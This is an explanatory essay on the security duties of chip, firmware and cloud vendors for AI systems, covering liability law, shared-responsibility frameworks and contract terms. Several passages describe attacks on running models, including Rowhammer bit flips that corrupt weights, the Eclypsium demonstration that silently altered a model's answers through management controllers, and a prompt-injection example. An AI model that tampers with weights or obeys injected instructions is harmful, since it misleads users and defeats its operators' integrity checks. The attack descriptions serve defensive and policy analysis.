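# The security obligations of hardware and infrastructure vendors for AI systems that run on their products

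## Who supplies the machines that AI runs on, and what can go wrong there

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) rarely make the machines it runs on. They buy or rent them from infrastructure vendors, the companies that supply the chips, servers, devices, data centres or cloud services on which an AI system runs. Cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out computing over a network. Those that rent mainly AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. Because infrastructure vendors control the equipment beneath the model, their mistakes can expose or corrupt an AI system even if its developer made none. A vendor's security obligations are what it must do, or has said it will do, to prevent such failures and respond to them. These obligations come from law, contracts, technical standards and public promises, and a harmed customer's chances of redress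 depend heavily on which of these applies.

### From the app to the building

Suppose a health insurer offers an app that answers medical questions, and a customer types in that he has chest pain. The insurer wrote the app, or paid someone to write it, but almost everything else involved in answering him belongs to others.

The app sends the question and the insurer's standing instructions (the system prompt) to model-serving software. This software has already loaded the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, into the memory of several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most large models run. It runs the question through the model in a batch with other users' questions and returns the model's answer.

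The serving software usually runs in a container, a package that holds a program and the files it needs and shares the host machine's operating system with other containers. The container often runs inside a virtual machine, which imitates a complete computer and has its own operating system. Cloud providers use a program called a hypervisor to run many virtual machines on one physical server, and they rely on it to keep their tenants (the customers who share these machines) apart. The operating system needs a driver to use the GPU. The chip's designer writes this driver, which has broad privileges on the machine.

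Firmware sits beneath the operating system. It is software stored in a hardware part, and it runs before anything else does. On most servers the main firmware is a type called UEFI, which starts the machine. Its Secure Boot function should let it start only software with an approved signature. Flaws in firmware can last a long time. AI models at Google and at Anthropic independently found a critical, 18-year-old UEFI flaw that lets an attacker bypass Secure Boot, as The Hacker News reported in *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). In December 2026 the firmware updates were still on their way to users.

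A server also contains smaller computers that few of its users know about. One is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets staff reconfigure the server, check its health and install firmware remotely, even when the server is switched off. Another is the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and memory, which cloud providers use for networking, storage and some security work. Both help operators run thousands of machines, and the same capabilities make them useful to intruders. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had its own security researchers examine BMC firmware from data centres. Their paper, *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits, and warns that one compromised controller can give lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet.

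The physical base of an AI system consists of chips, the servers that hold them, and a building with power, cooling, locks and guards. The table shows who usually makes each part and who usually runs it when an AI company rents computing power.

| Part | Usual maker | Usual operator |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The business that offers it, or a contractor | The same business |
| Model-serving software | Open-source projects such as vLLM, AI developers, Nvidia | The AI developer, or a cloud provider that sells ready-made access to models |
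| Container and virtual machine | Open-source projects, software firms, cloud providers | The provider runs the hypervisor; the tenant runs what is inside |
| Operating system and driver | Linux distributors or Microsoft; the chip designer | The tenant or the provider, depending on the service |
| Firmware | Chip designers, server makers, specialists such as AMI | The provider |
| Management controller and DPU | Component makers such as ASPEED and Nvidia | The provider |
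| Chip and server | Designers such as Nvidia and AMD, factories such as TSMC, assemblers such as Dell and Supermicro | The provider |
| Building | Construction, power and cooling firms | The provider, or a landlord such as Equinix |

Makers are responsible for designing the product and repairing its flaws, while operators are responsible for settings, updates, staff and physical access. One company often has both sets of duties, as when Google designs chips and rents them out. There are also more suppliers than a table can show. Eclypsium, an American firmware security company, quotes Nvidia's description of supercomputers in which hundreds of miles of optical cable join tens of thousands of GPUs. Each cable, switch and power unit has a manufacturer too.

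Smaller AI models run directly on phones and PCs, with no cloud provider in between. Apple, Samsung or Lenovo supplies the device, and a firm such as Qualcomm or Intel may supply the chip. The owner becomes the operator, usually without knowing it, and no staff monitor the device. In August 2026 the security company Oasis disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw, a program that Nvidia had released in March as a safer way to run AI agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), a single visit to a malicious website could give an attacker full control of the model server on a developer's computer. Oasis had told Nvidia before publishing, and Nvidia issued a fix. By then the researchers had shown that the model's altered behaviour could persist, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).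 The hardware was sound in this case, and Nvidia's obligation arose from software that it gave away to go with its chips.

### What an attacker can gain

Whoever controls a lower layer can generally read and change what runs above it. According to Eclypsium, a hidden backdoor in the firmware of an Nvidia DGX server's management controller could control all the software on the server, including language models, their training data and their results. Some newer chips limit this by encrypting data to hide it even from the machine's operator, a technique called confidential computing.

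A model's weights are usually the most valuable thing to copy. Training a leading model is expensive, but the weights are a set of files, and anyone who copies them has the model. Encryption on disk protects those files only until the serving software loads them, because they must be decrypted for the GPU to use them. RAND, an American research institute, warned in 2024 that if AI advanced rapidly, protecting weights adequately would require investments starting immediately.

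Users' data passes through the same memory. An intruder in the host machine could read what the insurer's customer told the app about his heart as easily as the model does. Researchers at North Carolina State University described a narrower leak, a hardware vulnerability called GATEBLEED that reveals information about a model's training data. In models that divide their work among specialised sub-networks, called experts, an attacker can also learn which experts handled a user's query. Samira Mirbagher Ajorpaz, one of the researchers, told NC State (2025) that the leak could also create legal liability if someone used it to prove that a company had trained on data it had no right to use.

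Attackers sometimes get in through the operator's own accounts, without needing a flaw in a chip. Nvidia runs Brev, a service that developers use to obtain GPU machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, an intruder was active there over 16 days and may have obtained keys to customers' virtual machines, though the investigation found no evidence of misuse.

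An attacker may also want to change what the model does, most crudely by damaging it. Researchers at the University of Toronto did this on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, using a method called Rowhammer. In this method, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows that the program isn't allowed to access. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* explains that flipping a single bit in the exponent of one weight is enough to do the harm. Computers store such a number as a fraction multiplied by a power of two, and the exponent is that power. In the common 16-bit format, switching the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277, far larger than the weights around it. *AI's hidden attack surface*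 (Osborne, 2026) reports that the attack cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The attacker needs to run a program on the same card, which a tenant on a shared GPU can do.

Damage on that scale is hard to keep secret, and it makes the service unusable. Attackers can achieve a similar effect with less effort, or at least stop operators from monitoring the machines. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes a flaw in an Nvidia program that relays GPU health readings. Anyone who could reach the program over the network could crash it without a password, and hundreds of GPU servers were exposed.

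### The Eclypsium and Nvidia demonstration

A subtle change to a model's answers is harder to achieve than a crash, and much harder to notice. On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published work it had done with Nvidia on this problem. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) says the work aimed to show how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without being detected by traditional security controls. Lyngaas (2026) first reported the story for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

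The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that researchers remotely altered a model's weights while it was running on an Nvidia platform. In one trial, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. The change took less than a minute, and users had no sign of it.

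The attack worked because the usual check happens before the model is loaded into memory. When Nvidia publishes a model in its catalogue, it lists every file with a hash, a short number computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the whole list. A customer can recompute the hashes and be confident that the files are the ones Nvidia released. But the check does not cover the copy in memory, which stays there for days or weeks. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium calling this "an integrity gap" between what the customer verified and what is producing the answers. Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium as saying that the running model depends on "a hierarchy of software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors,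 and I/O devices". An attacker could tamper with the model from any of these, and the host machine is the easiest target. Geller also relays an example that may matter more to businesses than the one about Taiwan, in which a model that writes software acquires a slight preference for insecure code.

As *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) explains, Eclypsium's demonstration makes two large assumptions, that the attacker already has access to the DPU or the management controller and that certain protections are off. It therefore shows what can follow a break-in at the lower layers, but not how likely a break-in is. Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block the route. Eclypsium's answer, in effect, is that the protections work only as well as operators configure them. These positions are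 compatible. The companies differ over how many operators leave the protections off, which the demonstration could not settle.

Other research makes Nvidia's reply less reassuring. One standard protection of this kind is the IOMMU, which restricts the parts of memory a device can reach. In later work called GPUBreach, the Toronto group used flipped bits in GPU memory to take full control of a machine with the IOMMU switched on, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. The group used the same workstation GPU as before but a different route from Eclypsium's, so the result does not refute Nvidia in this case. It does show that one memory protection may not be enough, even when set correctly. The group reported the attack to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft in November 2025. Google paid a $600 bounty, and Nvidia said it might update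 a security notice from the previous July.

Both partners had a commercial interest in the findings. Eclypsium sells integrity checks for AI infrastructure, and its press release announces that it has joined Inception, Nvidia's programme for start-ups. Nvidia offers a monitoring service, DOCA Argus, that looks for threats in the memory of running AI systems. The service runs on Nvidia's DPU, one of the two components that Eclypsium's attacker already has. But the mechanism deserves belief, because two independent hardware security specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and thought them credible, and a chip company gains little from inventing a weakness in its own platform. Buyers should treat Eclypsium's warning that China, Russia or the United States might use it against chosen targets as a judgement about the future.

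The demonstration leaves it unclear whom the insurer's customer should blame. A specialist firm may have written the faulty controller firmware, a server maker shipped it, a cloud provider left a protection off, and the AI developer checked the model only once. Eclypsium wants AI developers to add safeguards and businesses to supervise them. Whether any of these parties is obliged to act depends on where the duty comes from.

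### Where obligations come from

A law binds a company whether or not the company agreed to it. Regulators enforce it, and in many cases people who have suffered harm can sue. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, authorities can order a manufacturer to withdraw a product from the market and can fine the manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each law applies only within its own jurisdiction, and legislators often use general terms, such as "appropriate" security, that give a firmware engineer little guidance.

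A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and ordinarily only they can enforce it. The remedy for a breach is compensation, a credit against future bills or the right to end the contract, and cloud providers commonly cap what they will pay. The insurer may have a claim against its cloud provider, but it has no contract with the firm that wrote the management controller's firmware. It depends on the provider having a good contract with the server maker, and the server maker having a good contract with that firm. The patient has no contract with any of them, but in Europe he may be able to claim from the manufacturer directly. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and allows such claims by injured people for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

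A technical standard is a document in which experts set out how to do something properly. Committees at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write standards, as do government agencies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nobody can sue a company just for ignoring a standard. But if the company has paid an auditor to certify that it follows one, the auditor can withdraw the certificate, and the company may lose customers.

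A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make. If the company breaks it, often the only consequence is complaints from journalists and customers. But in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive their customers, and a false statement about security may count as deception. In 2025 the FTC alleged that GoDaddy, one of the largest web-hosting companies, had lax security that contradicted its advertising, and required it to set up a proper security programme. A regulator can show that a promise was false only if the promise was specific, so companies have a reason to keep their promises vague.

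### How a voluntary text hardens

Many voluntary standards have later become binding without a change in wording, most quickly when buyers require them. NIST has no power to punish anyone, but thousands of companies must follow its publication SP 800-171, on protecting sensitive government information, because the Pentagon puts it into their contracts. A supplier that bills the government while falsely claiming to comply risks a suit for triple damages under the False Claims Act. Congress chose a similar method for AI in Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to write it into procurement rules.

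Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* already advertises the company's product as meeting NIST SP 800-223 on high-performance computing, especially its advice on cleaning shared machines between jobs. SP 800-223 is guidance, not a requirement, but vendors competing for government customers will find it hard to ignore.

Legislators can also cite a voluntary text in a law. A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defence against data breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO's. Adopting a framework remains voluntary, but a business that does not adopt one cannot use the defence.

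Courts work more slowly and less predictably. In a negligence case, a judge or jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and can compare the defendant's conduct with a published standard. Following industry custom protects companies less than they may suppose. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. No statute required the radios, and few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry may lag in adopting available devices, and that courts must in the end decide what prudence requires. On that reasoning, a firmware maker that omits a protection included in its own industry's standard would struggle to call the omission reasonable, even if it had never promised to follow the standard.

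## Where the provider's responsibility ends and the customer's begins

Learned Hand returned to reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. He wrote that a defendant is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it guarded against, multiplied by the probability of that harm. He had already admitted that these quantities are very hard to measure. In a case about AI infrastructure, a court would have to estimate how likely someone was to exploit a flaw in a management controller, and what a copied model was worth to its owner.

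Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a Yale Law Journal article, proposed that courts decide which party was better placed to judge whether a precaution was worth its cost and to act on that judgement. This is an easier question than whether the precaution was in fact worth its cost. They call this party the cheapest cost avoider. Legislators and contract drafters can use the same test, since they have to choose in advance who will carry a duty.

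### Why the supplier is often the right party

The argument for placing security duties on infrastructure vendors has four premises: the vendor controls the part, the vendor can repair it more cheaply than anyone else, customers cannot inspect it, and the vendor will spend too little on security if others bear the loss.

Control matters because a party cannot fix flaws in a component it cannot change. Suppliers hold the source code and signing keys for their firmware, so for most components nobody else can produce a fix that the machine will accept. A cloud customer often cannot even find out which firmware its rented server runs.

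A single repair by the vendor also protects every buyer. Suppose a vendor has sold a flawed server component to 1,000 customers. The vendor could fix the flaw for $2m, or each customer could work around it for $5,000, perhaps by switching off a feature and adding monitoring. If nobody acts, the expected loss from attacks is $10m, or $10,000 per customer.

| Who acts | Cost of acting | Remaining expected loss | Total |
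|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| All 1,000 customers | $5m | $0 | $5m |
| The vendor | $2m | $0 | $2m |

Under Hand's formula, either side would be negligent if it did nothing, since both precautions cost less than the loss. Calabresi and Hirschoff's test assigns responsibility to the vendor, because its repair costs $3m less than the workarounds.

A duty gets the repair made without the customers having to bargain for it. In theory they could arrange it themselves by paying the vendor $2,000 each. Calabresi and Hirschoff define the cheapest cost avoider by this kind of payment, as the party that whoever bears the loss would gain most by paying to change its behaviour. But 1,000 companies that don't know each other will not organise the payment, and each would gain by letting the other 999 pay. The vendor may well recover the money through its prices. *Market Incentives for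 AI Safety Investment* (2026) makes the same point about AI model providers, which might easily pass on the cost of liability through higher fees. A customer that pays $2,000 more for the component is still $3,000 better off than one that has to arrange a workaround.

Whether the vendor or its customers should deal with a flaw depends on how many customers there are. If there are fewer than 400, working around the flaw costs them less in total than repairing it would cost the vendor. The case for supplier duties is therefore much stronger for mass-produced chips and firmware than for a part built for a handful of customers.

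These figures assume that customers know about the flaw, but they usually don't. *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by Ross Anderson, explains the consequences using the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Half the cars are good and worth $3,000, half are bad and worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, so only bad cars are left and the price falls to $1,000. A server maker that spends $2m on better firmware is in the same position as the owner of a good car, because buyers can't tell that the firmware is better.

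A warning does not always shift the decision about a risk to the customer. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A user who has been warned can sensibly decide whether to take the risk only if he knows that he is vulnerable and has an alternative, whereas the manufacturer can look for a safer version. If the product is a cosmetic with many substitutes, a clear warning to the people at risk may be enough to shift the decision to them. A warning probably isn't enough if the product is the only drug that will save the user's life. Companies that need the fastest AI chips have few suppliers, so when they receive a security notice, their position is closer to the patient's than to the cosmetic buyer's.

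Anderson's evidence for the last premise comes from cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled test, but the theory predicts this pattern. Anderson later reduced the problem, in *The Threat*, to a case in which "Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure".

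*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models how much effort businesses put into checking the AI agents they deploy. Each additional bit of checking costs more than the last, and a business bears only part of the loss when an agent fails. It therefore stops when a little more checking would cost more than its share of the loss prevented. It would be better for society if the business continued until the extra cost equalled the full loss prevented. Any business that bears less than the full loss therefore checks too little.

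The hypothetical vendor has a simpler choice, which is whether to spend $2m on the repair. It will do so if it expects to bear more than a fifth of the $10m loss. If it expects to bear none of the loss, it saves $2m by doing nothing. Expected harm to its reputation may count toward that fifth, but only for failures that customers can trace to the component.

### Unforeseen uses, careless customers and small firms

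A maker of general-purpose parts can object that it does not know what buyers will do with them. The same GPU may render a film, run a chatbot or help to design a drug. Calabresi and Hirschoff illustrate the problem with a lawnmower. Someone who drives it along the pavement is better placed than the maker to weigh the danger. But a maker that warns against mowing among stones may still have to compensate a passer-by hit by a stone, because it knows that people will mow there anyway. The maker's responsibility depends on the uses it can realistically expect, even if its manual forbids them.

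A company that sells GPUs for data centres can expect that tenants will share them, that some tenants will be hostile, and that the GPUs' memory will hold valuable model weights. It cannot know that an insurer will use them to run an app that advises people with chest pain. The objection therefore limits the company's duty to the security of the GPU itself, such as keeping one program out of another's memory. The insurer has to judge whether its app is safe to offer.

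Customers also differ in how much they can lose. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 customers hold valuable models and face $9m of the $10m expected loss. If only those 100 buy the $5,000 workaround, they spend $500,000, and the other 900 still face $1m of expected loss. The total of $1.5m is less than the cost of the vendor's repair. Customers know better than the vendor whether they are among the 100, but they can act only if the vendor tells them about the flaw. A duty to disclose the flaw may therefore be justified even where a duty to repair it is not.

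Some critics doubt that courts can apply the test at all. Rizzo, in *The Economics of Strict Liability*, argues that nobody has an objective measure of social cost and that technology changes too unpredictably for a judge to identify the cheaper cost avoider. The objection is fair in close cases, but it should not reassure suppliers, because Rizzo concludes that strict liability, under which the injured party need not prove carelessness, is better than negligence.

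Supplier duties can make customers careless. In an example from Calabresi and Hirschoff, an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. If the law refuses compensation to careless victims, the injurer can skip the $5 precaution and leave the victim to spend $50, which wastes $45. If the law always compensates victims, those who could have prevented an accident most cheaply have no reason to do so. Their solution, within Hand's approach, is to refuse compensation only when prevention would have cost the victim less than the injurer. Under that rule, a customer that never changes a default password bears the loss when someone guesses it, and a vendor bears losses caused by its own firmware. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* adds a reason to draw such a line: sellers might offer fewer security products if they had to carry risks outside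 their control, such as a buyer's sloppy installation.

Small suppliers have the strongest objection to liability. The $2m repair costs $2,000 per customer when spread over 1,000 customers, but a rival with 100 customers would have to charge each $20,000, twice what each expects to lose. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that once failures have a price, companies that sell AI agents will compete on their capacity to absorb losses, which favours those with large balance sheets. Calabresi and Hirschoff, writing about drug companies, accept that liability could reduce the number of producers, but they would rather subsidise the industry than excuse it from liability.

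But by the same arithmetic, the small rival should not always have to make the repair. Its 100 customers could work around the flaw for a total of $500,000, so they can avoid the harm more cheaply than the rival can, as long as they know about the flaw. Legislators can meet much of this objection by requiring every supplier to disclose flaws and requiring costlier measures only from suppliers with many customers. In any case, the market for AI chips was concentrated before anyone proposed such duties.

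### How cloud providers divide the work

Cloud providers had to divide security tasks with their customers long before they sold AI. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware, the host operating system and the virtualisation software. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which always includes looking after its own data and deciding who may use it.

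Some security tasks fall to the provider or the customer depending on the service. A customer that rents a virtual server on Amazon EC2 must update its operating system, install and patch its own applications, and configure the firewall that AWS supplies. With Amazon S3, a managed storage service, AWS also runs the operating system and platform, while the customer must classify its data, choose encryption options and set permissions. Other tasks fall to both parties. AWS patches the infrastructure while the customer patches its virtual server, and each trains its own staff.

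This division broadly fits the economic argument, since a tenant cannot guard a data centre and AWS cannot know which of a tenant's files are secret. But AWS drew the line itself, and its model lists the tasks it expects customers to do but doesn't specify what they will receive if AWS does its own tasks badly.

Microsoft has extended the idea to AI with three layers: the AI platform that runs the model, the application people see, and usage, which covers what people do with it. Whoever performs a task generally has the security duties that come with it. On rented servers (infrastructure as a service), Microsoft provides the infrastructure and the customer secures its own models, data and applications. With a finished product such as Copilot (software as a service), Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application stack. With Azure's managed AI services (platform as a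 service), Microsoft secures the underlying platform and shares responsibility with the customer for the model's design, tuning and integration.

Microsoft advises customers to begin with finished products because these demand the least security expertise, and they are also the products for which the customer buys everything from Microsoft. Its scheme puts model weights in the platform layer, beside the infrastructure that runs the model. On rented servers, the customer brings the weights but Microsoft owns the machine that holds them in memory, so that layer has two owners. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, by one of the company's security executives, divides the responsibility more clearly. The provider secures the GPUs, the virtualisation layer and the network, and a customer that deploys its own model on them is responsible for securing its weights.

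### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

On 26 May 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that includes cloud and chip companies, released an AI shared responsibility model for the whole industry. AWS had published no AI version of its own model by then. CoSAI (2026) presents the industry-wide version as a way to end the disputes that follow an incident, when the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the tenant and the application team blames the AI model's limits.

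*We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an April 2026 opinion piece in Security Boulevard, describes a similar experience. The author's company reported flaws in several AI tools, and almost every vendor replied that the problem was outside the scope of its security programme. The piece comes from a security company and names none of the vendors, so it shows that such disputes happen but not how often.

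CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers and each layer into components. Its central rule is that exactly one party should be accountable for each component, even if other companies do or support some of the work. The table lists the layers and what the provider contributes to each. The customer is responsible for most of the rest.

| Layer | Provider's part on rented servers | Provider's part on a managed platform |
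|---|---|---|
| AI business and usage: policy, legal compliance, staff training | Platform compliance, separation of tenants | Usage monitoring, administrative tools |
| AI information: data and access to it | Data location and isolation | Identity systems, encryption, compliance certificates |
| AI application: the product built on the model | Access management for the infrastructure | Development tools, deployment infrastructure |
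| AI platform: the systems that run the model | Computing, storage, networking | Model catalogue, computing, interfaces, basic guardrails |
| AI model provider: training and supply of the model | Depends on the source of the model | The model itself, depending on its licence |

On rented servers, the customer is responsible for the operating system, the model-serving software, the guardrails and the monitoring. On a managed platform, the customer mainly chooses and evaluates a model, decides how to fine-tune it and builds the application.

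CoSAI illustrates the rule with a prompt injection, an attack in which someone slips instructions into the text that a model reads. In the example, the attack makes a chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting that susceptibility. The cloud provider is responsible for infrastructure protections that limit the damage, such as tenant isolation. The application developer should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the business that deployed it should have classified the data properly. This division helps an incident team decide whom to call, but it does not establish which of the four parties should compensate the person whose data leaked.

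CoSAI's summary table for rented servers is confusing because it marks all five layers both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". CoSAI defines "customer-owned" as the customer being fully accountable, with no default controls from the provider, and "provider-managed" as the provider owning and operating the layer. Both cannot be true of the same component. CoSAI presumably means that each side owns its own part of a layer, and the appendix supports this reading because it makes the cloud provider accountable for AI computing infrastructure. A customer that reads only the summary could easily conclude that it is responsible for all five layers or for none of them.

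CoSAI also says a customer should ask a cloud provider for at least three kinds of proof: a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent accounting firm examines whether security controls worked over a period of months; a summary of a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in; and incident terms that commit the provider to response times. These requests are reasonable, and large providers already satisfy most of them.

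Anderson gives a reason to be cautious about any report that the supplier pays for. Under the American "Orange Book" scheme, the government evaluated products it intended to use. Under its European counterpart, and later the international Common Criteria, vendors hired the evaluators and had a motive to shop around for whoever would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the Common Criteria approach unsatisfactory in all of them. Cloud providers hire their SOC 2 auditors in the same way. None of the three documents would ordinarily show a tenant whether the provider had switched on the memory protections that must be off for Eclypsium's attack to work.

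That attack shows that the party accountable for a model's integrity can lack the control needed to protect it. CoSAI makes whoever serves the model responsible for protecting its integrity both when it loads and while it runs. On rented servers, this is the tenant. But Eclypsium changed the weights through the management controller or the DPU, which a tenant can neither see nor configure. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the duty belongs to the provider, which can see and configure these components.

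One of the framework's two larger gaps is that it assigns no duties to the firms that write GPU drivers and controller firmware. CoSAI defines eight roles: agent platform provider, application developer, data provider, user, governance team, model provider, model server and AI platform provider. None is a chip or server maker, although Intel and Dell employees helped write or review the text. A generous reader might count Nvidia as an AI platform provider, since these supply "compute resources", but CoSAI's examples are internal infrastructure teams, cloud providers and companies that sell access to models.

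The CoSAI framework also explicitly leaves penalties, liability and repairs to law, contracts and company policy. It identifies who is accountable and what evidence shows it, and tells users to settle the consequences in the contract between each supplier and customer.

### What the contracts offer

Most customers of a cloud provider accept its standard terms. In its terms updated on 1 June 2026, AWS (2026) promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" designed to help customers secure their content. The customer must configure the services properly and protect and back up its content. AWS supplies the services "as is" and gives no warranty that content will be secure.

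The agreement also limits what either side can recover from the other. It excludes lost profits, lost customers and "the value of your content", and caps the total for all other losses at what the customer paid for the affected service in the 12 months before the liability arose. The limits extend to AWS's licensors, which could include a chip maker whose software AWS uses, although a court might not let a company rely on a contract it did not sign.

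A cap of this kind can remove the incentive that the economic argument depends on. Suppose the invented vendor's $10m expected loss is a one-in-ten chance of losing $100m, or $100,000 for each of its 1,000 customers. If customers pay $10,000 a year and their contracts cap each claim at a year's fees, the vendor can owe at most $10m. Its expected loss falls to $1m, which is less than the $2m repair. Fees would have to exceed $20,000 a year for the threat of claims alone to justify the repair, and even that assumes the contract covers the loss.

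Where the law allows, an AWS customer must defend AWS against third-party claims about the customer's use of the services and cover the resulting losses. The 12-month cap does not apply to these payments. If the patient with chest pain sued AWS over the insurer's app, AWS could ask the insurer to pay, though the patient is more likely to sue the insurer. In a case that CoSAI cites, Air Canada had to pay a passenger $812.02 after its chatbot misstated its policy on bereavement fares. A business that offers an AI product can thus have to compensate people for failures that began with its suppliers and recover very little from those suppliers.

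Service credits compensate customers for downtime, not for security breaches. AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* measures the percentage of minutes in a month that EC2 was available. のんピ's Japanese blog post *単一のEC2インスタンスのSLAが 90% から 99.5% に変更されました* lists the credits that applied when AWS raised its target for a single server to 99.5%: 10% of the charge if availability fell below 99.5%, 30% below 99% and 100% below 95%. On those terms, a server that costs $10,000 a month and fails for five hours earns its user a $1,000 credit, but the user gets no credit if an intruder spends the month copying model weights from the server without interrupting it.

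The terms of other AWS services show how narrow the remedy is. For AWS Compute Optimizer, a tool that recommends server sizes, AWS applies credits to future bills and gives no refund. AWS's *Amazon Elastic Block Store Service Level Agreement*, which covers disk storage, limits customers to the listed remedies for unavailability, non-performance "or other failure" to provide the service, unless the main agreement provides otherwise. Lawyers could dispute whether a security breach is a failure to provide storage.

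Chip makers typically license their drivers and other software on similar terms, "as is" and with liability excluded or tightly capped. Their supply contracts with large cloud providers are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft or Google has obtained better terms.

Courts may not enforce some of these limits. *The Institutional Window* (2026), which compares promises of liability across five legal systems, includes mandatory limits among the rules that determine how small a cap may lawfully be. German and Austrian law treat standard terms differently from negotiated ones. AWS revised its liability clause in September 2025 to refer to limits imposed by applicable law, and its cap does not apply where the law forbids one. Customers with large budgets can also negotiate. Everyone else gets the standard agreement, which AWS can change by posting a new version on its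 website.

### When one tenant copies another's model

Suppose two companies rent capacity on the same GPU server. One exploits a flaw in the chip maker's software to read the other's memory and copy its model weights. The chip maker has not yet released a fix, and neither the victim nor the cloud provider has made an obvious mistake. Researchers have found flaws that could allow such an attack.

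If the victim rented servers, the cloud provider is accountable for failing to keep the tenants apart. AWS and Oracle treat virtualisation as the provider's task, and CoSAI lists separating tenants among the provider's duties. The victim is accountable for its weights, so an investigator would ask whether it limited access to them and used confidential computing where the provider offered it.

This answer is harder to apply when the flaw is in the chip maker's software. Chip makers supply software for the host machine, which the provider patches, and drivers for the virtual server, which the tenant patches. The provider is responsible for fixing a flaw in the host software. If the flaw is in a driver, an attacking tenant controls its own copy and has an incentive to leave it unpatched, so the victim could update promptly and still lose its model. A provider therefore cannot let the isolation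 of tenants depend on software that a tenant controls, and it should be held responsible for the failure even though most responsibility tables would list "operating system and drivers" on the customer's side.

On a managed service, the provider runs the host, the virtual servers, the drivers and the serving software. It is accountable for isolation and every patch, and the customer could have done little to prevent the theft. Responsibility for the stolen weights is harder to assign. Suppose the victim had fine-tuned another company's model and the thief took the result. CoSAI's framework makes the original model's developer accountable for "fine-tuning and customization", although that company may have no access to the servers. It assigns fine-tuning decisions to the customer and computing infrastructure to the provider. No component in the framework covers the secrecy of weights in memory.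 The closest is a general requirement for the model server to run models in isolated environments. The words "model theft" occur only in a sample prompt that users can give to a chatbot to work out who owns the risk.

| Task | Rented servers | Managed service |
|---|---|---|
| Keep tenants apart | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Patch the host | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Patch drivers in the virtual server | Each tenant | Cloud provider |
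| Keep the weights secret | Tenant, as far as its own settings allow | Unclear: provider, tenant or original developer |
| Write the fix | No role assigned; only the chip maker can | No role assigned; only the chip maker can |
| Compensate the victim | Left to law and contract | Left to law and contract |

Suppose the victim spent $50m on training the model and pays $3m a year for the servers. Under terms like AWS's, it would first have to show that the provider's security measures were not reasonable and appropriate, which is difficult if the flaw was unknown. If it succeeded, it could recover at most $3m. The exclusions for lost profits and the value of content would probably remove most of the claim before the cap applied, leaving items such as the cost of the investigation. No service credit would be due, because the servers never went down.

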